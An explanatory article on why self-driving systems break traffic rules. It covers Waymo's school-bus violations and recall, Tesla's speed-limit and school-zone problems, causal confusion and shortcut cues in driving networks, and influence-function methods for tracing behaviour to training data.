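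However, these planners received the type of each sign as data, so they didn't have to read the signs. The benchmark also excludes signs with time restrictions, so its bus lanes are closed all day. The method could extend to timed signs, because a simulator can run the same street at 8:59 and at 9:01 with everything else unchanged, a comparison that internet videos will almost never provide.

### How much data a new country takes

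Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software, has published figures for its move from the UK to the US. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve's system was "approaching UK-equivalent performance" after the company collected 500 hours of American driving over eight weeks. The new behaviours included turning right on red and merging onto freeways. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports a fivefold improvement after the first 100 hours and a 40-fold improvement after 400 more.

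These are the company's own claims, and a 40-fold improvement is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A car that needed help every kilometre would still need it every 40 km. The figures also describe overall driving, which consists mostly of common situations. If a car passes one timed sign per hour and its driving is spread evenly over the same 16-hour day, it makes 500 passes in 500 hours, but only about 21 fall within five minutes of one of the four switching times. Average performance can therefore approach the British level even when the data contain hardly any evidence about when a timed lane opens.

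Wayve has since made broader claims. In June 2025, it described driving one model in 90 cities with "No retraining. No region-specific coding" (Wayve, 2025). By February 2026 the number had passed 500, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor. That count covers cities where the system drove without city-specific fine-tuning. But the training data came from more than 70 countries, so the system could already have been trained on a country's signs before driving in a new city there.

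More footage may not be the best remedy if a network recognises a sign but has not learned the local rule. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) used 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes in six countries to test models that process images and text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.0% of the American perception questions correctly, but only 16.4% of the Japanese ones. Adding the relevant rule to the prompt raised the Japanese score to 82.4% with the same images, so the model had been missing the rule. A wrong rule in the prompt lowered the scores of the untuned models, which did not check it against the scene. *GeoDrive-Bench* tested answers rather than driving, though other researchers have adapted a car's plans by supplying a written traffic manual.

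Something similar may have happened in Belgium, where China's limits on exporting video do not apply. In July 2026 Johanna.be, a road-safety group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD over about 400 km. The screen showed that the car had recognised 30 km/h signs, but it often then displayed a limit of 50, according to Emirates 24/7's *Belgian Safety Group Says Tesla FSD Misreads Speed Limits*. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* reports that the display was wrong in 90% of 30 km/h zones and that the car exceeded the limit in 55% of them. As with red lights, the car may not be acting on what the screen shows.

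### Active school zones

School-zone speed limits in the US also often apply only at certain times, such as during posted hours on school days or while warning lights flash. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones. The agency opened case DP26010 on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. It estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected, all of them model-year 2026 Model Ys and Cybercabs. It lists four incidents, including three social media reports from the petition, and no crashes or injuries.

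The claim is still an allegation under review. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition, until about 21 January 2027, to grant or reject it, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026). A formal investigation will follow only if the agency grants the petition.

As with the cars that ran red lights, even clear videos of speeding would not show the cause. The car might have read the sign but wrongly treated the zone as inactive. Or it might have matched the speed of other drivers, which is how Tesla describes FSD's behaviour in a study that Emirates 24/7 mentions. Training on more examples of ordinary traffic could make the car more likely to match other drivers' speed.

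## Waymo's repeated updates for stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers who meet a school bus that is letting children on or off must stop, and stay stopped while the bus flashes its red lights and extends the stop sign on its left side. These signals show drivers when the rule applies, whereas bus lane hours require them to read small print and check the time. Yet Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passed stopped school buses at least two dozen times in the 2025/26 school year, including some times after a software update that was supposed to prevent it.

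### Atlanta, September 2025

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side. It passed close to children who were getting off, and then passed the extended stop arm. Waymo said the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. That is plausible for the moment when the car set off, because the stop arm was on the far side of the bus.

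NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October after seeing a media report. It knew of only this incident but thought earlier ones were likely, given that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

### How one update disturbed another behaviour

Waymo's engineers found a cause that same month, while looking into why its cars were passing school buses more often. The company set it out in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In simplified form, two instructions were in conflict:

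hold: stay stopped while the bus's red lights flash or its stop arm is out

make way: move on if the car is blocking a bus or another priority vehicle

The make-way feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. Then a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

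A change to prediction caused the problem by altering the information that the make-way feature used; Waymo does not blame a change to the school-bus rule itself. This is a failure of locality, because changing one part of the system affected how another behaved. Even when engineers can replace just one module, they still have to retest how the other parts use its new output.

Waymo, which argues for combining learned and engineered parts, does not specify in the filing whether the prediction method or the make-way feature was a trained network or written code. The case therefore does not prove that a learned policy failed to follow a rule, because ordinary code with its priorities in the wrong order could produce the same behaviour.

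On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The update reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. It prioritized holding for the bus over making way, and included other school bus improvements that the filing does not describe.

### Nineteen violations and a recall

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on its buses that record passing cars. On 20 November, its lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listing 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a Waymo car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

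Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. But the rollout took until 17 November, so some of those five cars may still have had the old software.

The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Suspending service in those hours would have protected the children without anyone having to find the fault. Waymo refused. Instead, it announced a voluntary recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Unlike Tesla's rolling-stop recall, this one changed nothing in the cars, because all of them had already received the update.

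Waymo linked 12 citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November, to the fault. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations are therefore missing from the company's count, but the fault may have caused them too. Police may not have issued a citation for every violation, and some violations may have happened after 14 November.

Other violations may predate the faulty August release, and those would need a different explanation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations since May 2025, and that Austin's count starts in August. These totals alone do not show whether any violations happened before the release.

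### Seven buses in a parking lot

On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update, another of its cars passed a stopped bus in Austin. The bus's lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, so the car probably had enough time to react.

Early that month, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for testing. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, describes a four-hour session with two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo described the purpose as "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", as Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

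Data on light patterns would help a car recognise that a bus's signals are on, but would help little with the conflict between holding and making way, which arises after the car has begun to yield. The test suggests that Waymo also saw recognition as a possible weak point, although the company has not published the data or its conclusions. Four hours in a parking lot would also leave out much of what happens on a street, such as traffic that hides the lights and other drivers who pass the bus.

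The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that two or three more violations followed the test. By mid-January the total had reached 24, five more than on 20 November. Waymo said its performance had improved, and the rate may have fallen, but there were too few violations to tell. Up to 20 November the district had counted about 1.5 violations a week. If three of the next eight weeks were school holidays, the district would have expected 7.5 violations in the remaining five weeks at the old rate. Even at that rate, there would be five or fewer about one time in four.

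Waymo has not made public what it changed after the December test. In November 2026 the company referred only to "significant improvements" in how its cars behave around school buses.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The best-documented violation took place in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had stopped on a four-lane street to pick up students, in daylight and clear weather, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.

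The Waymo car, with no one inside, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a collision.

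The November update could not have prevented this, because it made the car hold for a bus with active signals, and the worker had just answered that this bus had none. NTSB does not explain why the worker answered "No", what the worker could see on the screen, or why the car needed help with strobing lights in clear daylight. A more cautious design could have kept the car waiting whenever the worker's answer conflicted with what its cameras detected, but the software's confidence in its detections is also unknown.

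NHTSA had asked about this arrangement almost six weeks earlier, in its letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency asked what criteria the software or a remote worker uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus, and how Waymo designs the remote workers' screens.

### Four places where a rule can fail

These incidents show why it is hard to diagnose a broken rule from the outside. The car may lack the rule and treat a loading bus like any parked vehicle. It may have the rule but fail to detect the trigger, for example because it does not recognise the flashing lights. Another instruction may override the rule, as the make-way feature did. Or a human may give the car a wrong answer, which it then acts on.

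All four can look the same on a bus camera. Hafezizadeh said that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some do not stop at all. Waymo's account of the override would explain a car that stops and then drives on, but the car would do the same if it had learned to stop and not to remain stopped. The override is a poor explanation for a car that never slows down, because the recall covers cars that were already "stopped or stopping", so a missed signal would explain that behavior better.

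| Incident | Best-supported failure | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Trigger not perceived, by Waymo's account | Whether the make-way feature also played a part |
| 12 citations, 25 September to 14 November | Rule overridden, by Waymo's account | The details of each case |
| Austin's other violations up to 20 November | None | The cause, and which software the cars had |
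| Austin, 1 December | None | The cause |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Wrong human answer | Why the car had to ask, and why the worker said no |
| Austin, 14 January and 25 March | None | The cause |

It is unclear whether the Atlanta incident was the first known case of the override, which Waymo's filing dates to the same day, 22 September. The filing doesn't name a city. In the filing, the car slowed to 5 mph and Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, whereas the Atlanta car stopped and appeared on the news.

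No published evidence suggests that the cars lacked the rule entirely, since they often stopped for buses before driving on. But only Waymo has reported the override, and no outside body has confirmed that the override caused all 12 citations.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo says that its cars do better than people in these situations. It first made the claim about the November update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. In January, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and that none of the incidents had led to a collision. His statement, published in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, includes no violation rate for Waymo or human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before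 deciding on the recall, but the filing does not include them.

People often break this rule. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus. If half of a year's passes happen between August and mid-January, Waymo's 24 were about 0.7% of the 3,500 in that period. Its cars therefore did better than the average Austin driver only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Neither Waymo nor the district has published that share.

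Waymo's general safety record is stronger. The company reports 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers have in the same cities, and Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* mentions two independent analyses that support its claim to be safer. These figures measure crashes, so they don't count the times a car illegally passes a loading bus and no child happens to step out in front of it.

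Human drivers and Waymo's cars also differ in how their violations arise, which an average doesn't show. Hafezizadeh credits part of Austin's decline to fewer repeat offenders, so some human drivers seem to have changed their habits. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a fault in it can recur in any of them until an update removes it.

### Two investigations in autumn 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate, and opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency found that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but it keeps the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had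 received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Austin's published counts show the opposite pattern, with 19 violations by 20 November and only five more by mid-January, so NHTSA must have counted many incidents missing from those totals. Some may come from other cities or later months. Others may be milder, because NHTSA's December 2025 letter also covered passing a bus whose stop arm was just beginning to extend.

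A majority of incidents after the update also does not mean that the cars got worse, because the period since the update was almost a year, while most of the fleet had run the faulty release for only about two months. To compare the two periods, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars met stopped buses in each. In the December letter, it asked Waymo for the number of encounters, but no answer has become public.

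NTSB opened its investigation, HWY26FH007, on 23 January 2026 and has since added the violation of 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The investigation was still open in November, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. CBS News expected it to take 12 to 14 months. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, allows up to 24 months, which would put the final report as late as January 2028. NTSB cannot order changes at Waymo, but it should name a probable cause in its report for the violations that nobody has yet explained.

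## Driving networks that learned the wrong cue

A recording of a drive doesn't show which cue the car acted on. Researchers can learn more in a simulator by replaying the same street with one thing changed. Since 2019, such tests have shown that driving policies often rely on a cue that merely accompanied the right action in the training data. The most persistent of these cues is the car's own recent motion, which was still the main influence on planned speed in at least one model tested in 2026.

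### Braking because the brake lamp is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks that learn from the same drives by behaviour cloning. Network A receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, while network B receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. A lamp on the dashboard lights up as soon as the driver brakes. In the recordings, the lamp predicts braking better than anything on the road does, so A learns to brake when the lamp is on. With the lamp hidden, B has to learn from the pedestrian in front of the car.

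On the road, A's lamp lights only when A brakes, and A brakes only when the lamp is lit, so A never brakes. A therefore drives worse than B, despite having more information. This mistake is called causal confusion, and it occurs when a policy treats something that accompanies or follows the expert's action as the cause of that action. Testing A on more recordings would not reveal the mistake, because the lamp is just as reliable a cue in those recordings.

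A policy can make this mistake without a lamp if it can see or infer its own previous action. Suppose 1,000 frames of driving contain ten separate braking episodes of ten frames each. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only when the action changes, on the first frame of each episode and the first frame after it. That makes 20 errors, so the policy is right in 98% of frames. On the road, the previous action is the policy's own, so it sets off with the brake released and never brakes.

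| Policy | Frames right in the recording | Episodes in which it would brake on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 90% | 0 of 10 |
| Repeats the previous action | 98% | 0 of 10 |
| Watches the road, reacts two frames late | 96% | 10 of 10 |

The policy in the last row makes four errors per episode, so it scores below the copier in a test on recordings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copycat problem. The paper's remedy helped when the policy received measurements, but brought no significant gain when it received images. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a paper on drone flight, describes a later approach that gives extra weight to the frames in which the action changes. In the example, a weight of 49 makes the 20 changes count as much as the other 980 frames, and the copier's score drops to 50%.

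De Haan and colleagues used the lamp only as an illustration. Their experiments used a simulated hopping robot, the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, and MountainCar, in which a weak car has to climb a hill. They gave one policy its previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the screen, and withheld it from another. Both policies predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings almost perfectly. But the policy that had the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never matched it. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better than the other policy but played worse.

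De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past path fitted the recordings better than a network that did not, but it drove worse. It covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other network, and needed 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3. It also had more collisions, 6.5 compared with 3.4, although the spread around each collision figure is almost as large as the figure itself.

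### Finding the cause by intervention

Statistics on the recordings cannot reliably distinguish an input that causes the expert's action from one that only accompanies it. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gave about the expert's action. The two real causes gave 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the previous action, which the expert ignored, gave 0.65, more than one of the real causes. To tell them apart, someone has to intervene, for example by switching on the brake lamp without braking and watching whether the expert reacts.

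Their repair starts by training one network to act as many policies. A causal graph here is a list of the inputs that cause the expert's action, so *n* inputs allow 2ⁿ possible graphs. For every training example, the researchers draw one list at random, set the inputs not on it to zero, and give the network the list along with the remaining inputs. After training, the network can drive with any list.

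The researchers then try different lists of inputs to find the right one. The network drives one episode with each list, and the researchers record the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each input adds to the reward. Later trials favour the inputs that seem to help, and the final policy keeps only those.

Suppose the inputs are the lamp and the pedestrian, and a drive earns 10 points if the car brakes in time and 0 if it does not. The policy that uses only the pedestrian earns 10. The policies that use only the lamp, both inputs or neither earn 0. Averaged over the four combinations of inputs, including the pedestrian adds 5 points and including the lamp subtracts 5, so the lamp is removed. With 30 inputs there would be over a billion combinations, but the regression fits only 30 weights and a constant. This shortcut assumes that each input helps or harms independently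 of the others.

Alternatively, the researchers collect the situations in which the lists lead to the most different actions, ask an expert what to do in them, and favour the lists whose actions match the answers.

On MountainCar and the hopping robot, test drives and asking the expert both identified the true causes. Test drives took tens of episodes, whereas another imitation method needed about 1,500 on the robot. DAgger, the standard method of repeatedly asking an expert, needed hundreds of questions on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the robot to earn similar rewards. In the Atari games, test drives improved all three policies and fully repaired two, but asking the expert did not work.

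These results do not carry over easily to a car. The method needs a list of separate inputs, and a single pixel is not a meaningful cause. For the games, the researchers compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, using a network trained to give each number a separate meaning. When they mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the reward after questioning the expert fell from −140 to −165. A street scene also contains far more than a Pong screen. Testing wrong lists of inputs means letting some cars crash, which is acceptable only in simulation.

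### Cars that stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) reports causal confusion in simulated city traffic. The policy received a camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed. It needs the speed to judge whether to accelerate or brake. But in a 30-second stop at a red light, recorded at ten frames a second, the driver presses the accelerator only at the end, so the rule "if the speed is zero, do nothing" is right in about 299 of 300 frames. A policy that learns this rule stops at the light and may not move off when it turns green. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

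A failure counted as inertia if the car stood still, without using the accelerator, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. Such failures became more common as the training data grew from 2 hours to 100, all from one simulated town. In an unfamiliar town with new weather and no traffic, the policy trained on 10 hours completed 91% of its routes and ran out of time on 4%. The policy trained on 100 hours completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%. Some timeouts may have other causes, and retraining on the same data with a different random seed changed the results considerably. But averages over four training runs of a similar network showed the same rise in inertia failures.

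The longer recordings added many more frames of the car stopped at lights but little variety. The policy trained on 100 hours ran fewer red lights than the one trained on less data in the town it knew (27% against 47%), but more in the new town (78% against 64%). It also got stuck more often in the new town. Together, these results suggest that its stops depended on something other than the lights.

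As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the image-processing part of the network to estimate the car's speed from the picture. This encourages it to pick up visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road. Some cars still failed to start moving, but in the new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, and only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic.

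### Steering towards the next point on the map

A false cue can also make a car drive better. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) studied why policies in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, stayed on route so well without being trained to recover from steering errors. These policies receive the route as target points, which are map positions in the middle of the lane about 30 m apart. The researchers trained one version of the TransFuser policy with these points and another with commands such as "turn right", which don't give the lane's position. The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed far from them, while the version with commands completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre.

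The researchers then forced the car out of its lane. The planned path bent towards the nearest target point, because the expert in the training data had always driven through these points. This brings the car back to the middle of its lane when the point is close, but makes it cut the corner and enter the oncoming lane when the point lies beyond a bend. In one such scene, the network's map of the road was quite accurate, but the car did not steer according to it.

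Jaeger and colleagues suspected a step that averaged features across the whole scene, discarding information about where things were. Replacing it with one that preserves positions raised route completion from 84% to 93% and cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from a shifted and rotated camera, much as NVIDIA had done in 2016, cut these collisions further, to 0.10 per kilometre. But the improved policy still receives target points, and Jaeger and colleagues warn that real maps may be less accurate than CARLA's.

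The researchers found another unplanned behaviour that turned out to be useful. The expert always aimed for 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h, but the network averaged these and planned speeds in between. The averaging slowed the car when it was unclear what would happen next. When the researchers made a version that chose the most likely speed instead, collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Removing an unintended behaviour may therefore also remove a safety margin.

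### Shortcuts in current models

Both kinds of shortcut also appear in newer models than the ones in which researchers first found them. *LEAD* (2025) finds that end-to-end policies use target points to correct their steering. It attributes this reliance to a mismatch between the expert, which follows a detailed route, and the policy, which gets only scattered points. It claims to reduce the reliance but not to eliminate it.

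There is more evidence on the car's own motion. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed that planners given only the car's own state, such as its speed, could match the best published results on nuScenes, a popular set of recordings. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (late 2025) proposes a design that processes the scene separately from the car's state, to stop models from extrapolating the car's motion instead of responding to the scene.

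Some developers hoped that models would avoid such shortcuts if they wrote out their reasoning before planning. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several such models on about 50,000 examples from real drives. A version with no images or written reasoning planned at least as well as the full version. Removing information about the car's state and route lowered the scores sharply, but removing the reasoning barely changed them. Reinforcement learning meant to strengthen the reasoning did not substantially change these results.

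*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a current model. The researchers studied Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, in pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane. When the obstacle was there, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. Yet a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal image features whether the obstacle was present. When the researchers steered the unchanged network using the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit it fell to 14.5%. All the remaining cases were at 8 m, where some vehicles left no room to stop. The model could therefore register the obstacle and plan a stop, but the obstacle had too little influence on the plan.

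Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time from 120 recorded clips of unusual events to see which inputs influenced the network's plan. Removing the car's past motion changed the planned distance along the road about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras. Steering depended much more on the cameras. The network's written reasoning had little effect on speed. When the researchers turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m.

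The failure persisted when the model drove in simulation and could keep replanning. In 24 scenes where it had to brake for a car that stopped ahead, it slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the car in 13. All the hazards in these tests were simulated. In 273 real scenes, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the object ahead (0.01). This is weaker evidence, because most of the objects were parked at the kerb and a good driver would not have braked for them either.

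Two other models had related problems. Senna chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not there was an obstacle, even though it often described the stopped vehicle. VaVAM, which receives video but no speed reading, hit obstacles in closed-loop driving as often as Alpamayo did, and left the road in most of its drives. Cercola and colleagues do not claim that these problems have a common cause. They also did not count cars that fail to move off, so it is unclear how common the original inertia problem still is.

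### Removing an input

The simplest way to look for a false cue is to run the policy on a situation, run it again without one input, and measure how much the plan changes. A large change shows that the policy depends on that input, which is not necessarily a fault, since any driver has to take speed into account. When the removed input is a camera image, the blank image that replaces it is also unlike anything in the training data, so part of the change may be a reaction to the blank image itself.

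Retraining the policy without the input avoids that problem, but the new policy may rely on a substitute. *Aero-VPA* withheld the last velocity command from its drone policy to keep the policy from copying it. The policy relied instead on the drone's measured velocity, which carries nearly the same information.

Song and colleagues propose a gentler test that slightly changes the car's recorded speed or past positions and checks whether the planning score drops sharply. The test detects policies that depend on an exact pattern of numbers, but a policy that follows its past speed could still pass, because a slightly different speed would only slightly change its plan.

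### Changing one element of the scene

Comparing matched scenes with and without an obstacle tests a cue more directly, because everything else stays the same. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, applied this idea to accident videos by covering either the object that had caused the accident or an irrelevant one. People changed their decision only when the cause was covered, whereas the models changed theirs about equally often in both cases. The models may not use the cause, but the covering itself may also have affected their decisions.

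Oh and Lee also tested whether it helps to train a model to explain what would have prevented the accident. With this training, the Qwen2.5-VL-3B model chose to stop in 46% of the cases that required it, up from 22%, but chose to keep its speed in only 45% of the cases where that was right, down from 59%. Its attention to the image did not change meaningfully. The model had become more cautious without getting better at telling the cases apart, so a test containing only dangerous scenes would have shown only the improvement.

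The choice of score can also mislead. When Cercola and colleagues gave VaVAM one repeated frame instead of a video, its plans never touched the obstacle because they had become too short to reach it.

Researchers can also make the change inside the network. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), altering a behaviour-cloning policy's internal prediction of where another vehicle would go changed the policy's own plan in 36 of 59 cases. This requires knowing where the network represents the prediction.

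### Comparing recordings with driving

Engineers can also test for a shortcut without guessing which cue the policy relies on. They first measure how far the policy's planned paths are from the paths people drove in recordings (open-loop testing). They then let the policy drive in a simulator, where its own actions determine what it sees next. A policy that does well on the recordings but badly in the simulator may be relying on a shortcut.

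*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) reports that removing up to 90% of the visual information raised the average error on recordings only from 0.311 m to 0.329 m, but lowered the score in simulated safety tests by up to 31.5%. Tests on recordings miss much of this effect partly because people rarely get into dangerous situations. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of frames in nuScenes in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle in its path at speed.

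This comparison shows that something is wrong but not which cue is responsible. A shortcut that works in the simulator can also score well. Steering towards target points raised route completion in CARLA, where the map is exact, so a developer who looked only at the driving score would have kept that shortcut.

### Cues that nobody listed

Someone has to think of a false cue before they can remove it or test for it directly. Checking 30 features one at a time takes 30 comparisons, and checking every pair takes another 435, but neither count includes features missing from the list. *CausalVAD* (2026) tries to train false associations out of a driving model, but it has to identify them from features the model has learned. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes a method that judges cues by physics and geometry instead of statistics, and works on a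 finished network without retraining. Physics and geometry are a sounder basis for deciding whether a nearby object should matter, but it is less clear how the method would handle the hours on a bus-lane sign, which have a legal meaning but no physical effect on the car. Another option is to trace a decision back to the training examples behind it, which does not require starting from a list of cues.

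Codevilla and colleagues found that their driving policy, tested in a simulated town, reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were more common in the training data. Few engineers would have thought to check whether a car brakes less reliably for vehicles of an unusual colour.

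## Tracing a behaviour back to its training examples

Engineers who don't know which cue a car relies on can start from its training data. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. Most methods define that contribution as how the output would change if the model had been trained without the example. For example, if a car rolls through a stop sign but would have stopped had one clip been left out of its training set, that clip helped cause the rolling stop.

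The direct way to find out whether a training clip contributed to a behaviour is to delete the clip, retrain the policy and compare the two versions. Testing every clip in a collection of a million this way takes a million training runs. Research on attribution is therefore mostly about predicting the result of retraining without doing it.

### The influence-function estimate

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions, an older technique from statistics, to neural networks. They calculate how far the trained model would shift if an example's weight in the loss changed slightly, rather than deleting the example.

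Let L(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and ℓ(z, θ) the loss on one example z. Training has found weights θ at which the gradient of L is zero. If z now counts slightly more, by an amount ε, the best weights have to satisfy

∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

The weights must move by some Δθ to make the two terms cancel again. A small move changes the gradient of L by HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. This gives

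Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Removing z from the average corresponds to ε = −1/n. To get the effect on a test case, multiply the shift by the gradient of the loss on that case:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A training example therefore has a large influence if its loss gradient is large for weights that the test output depends on, and if the other examples do little to constrain those weights.

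The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum of the loss, and that the loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). A simple classifier of handwritten digits meets these conditions, and its estimates closely matched the results of retraining. Deep networks do not meet them, but Koh and Liang still got useful estimates for a small image network. However, they retrained that network from its existing weights, which keeps it near its old solution and makes the result easier to estimate than if they had retrained from scratch.

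The Hessian is also enormous. For the 250,000 weights of NVIDIA's 2016 steering network, it would have 62.5 billion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by computing only its product with a given vector, which takes about as long as computing a gradient.

### Four recorded stops

Suppose a policy has a single weight, the speed v at which it passes a stop sign, and trains on four clips with speeds of 0, 4, 4 and 4 mph. The v that minimizes squared error is the mean, 3 mph. How much did the one full stop contribute to that value?

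The gradient of the loss on the 0 clip is 2 × (3 − 0) = 6, and the curvature is 2. Removing the clip should therefore raise the speed by (1/4) × 6 / 2 = 0.75, to 3.75. Retraining on the three remaining clips gives 4, a rise of 1.

The same error affects the test loss. If the correct speed is 0, the test loss is v², which is currently 9 and has a gradient of 6. The formula predicts a rise of 6 × 0.75 = 4.5, but the true rise is 7, from 9 to 16.

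The estimate is too low because it uses the curvature from all four clips, while the three that remain after the removal have less curvature in total. A classic correction divides the estimate by one minus the removed clip's share of the curvature. This gives 0.75 / (1 − 1/4) = 1, which matches the result of retraining. In large datasets, a single example has a negligible share. With 1,000 zeros and 3,000 fours, the estimate for removing one zero is wrong by about one part in 4,000. But if the engineer removes all 1,000 zeros together, the estimates again add up to 0.75, while retraining again gives 1.

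### Predicting the result of retraining

Influence estimates have a bigger problem in deep networks, where they often predict the effect of retraining poorly. The stopping example doesn't show this because its loss is bowl-shaped. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) returned to actual retraining, but used the same set of trained networks to answer many questions. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. For each test picture, they fitted a linear regression that predicts a classifier's output from which training pictures it had seen. Each training picture's coefficient estimates its contribution to that output.

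These regressions, called datamodels, predicted the average output of classifiers trained on new random halves of the training set, with a correlation above 0.99. The correlation was 0.96 when the researchers instead removed specially chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 pictures. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train. If a driving policy took one day, training 300,000 of them would take more than 800 years on one machine.

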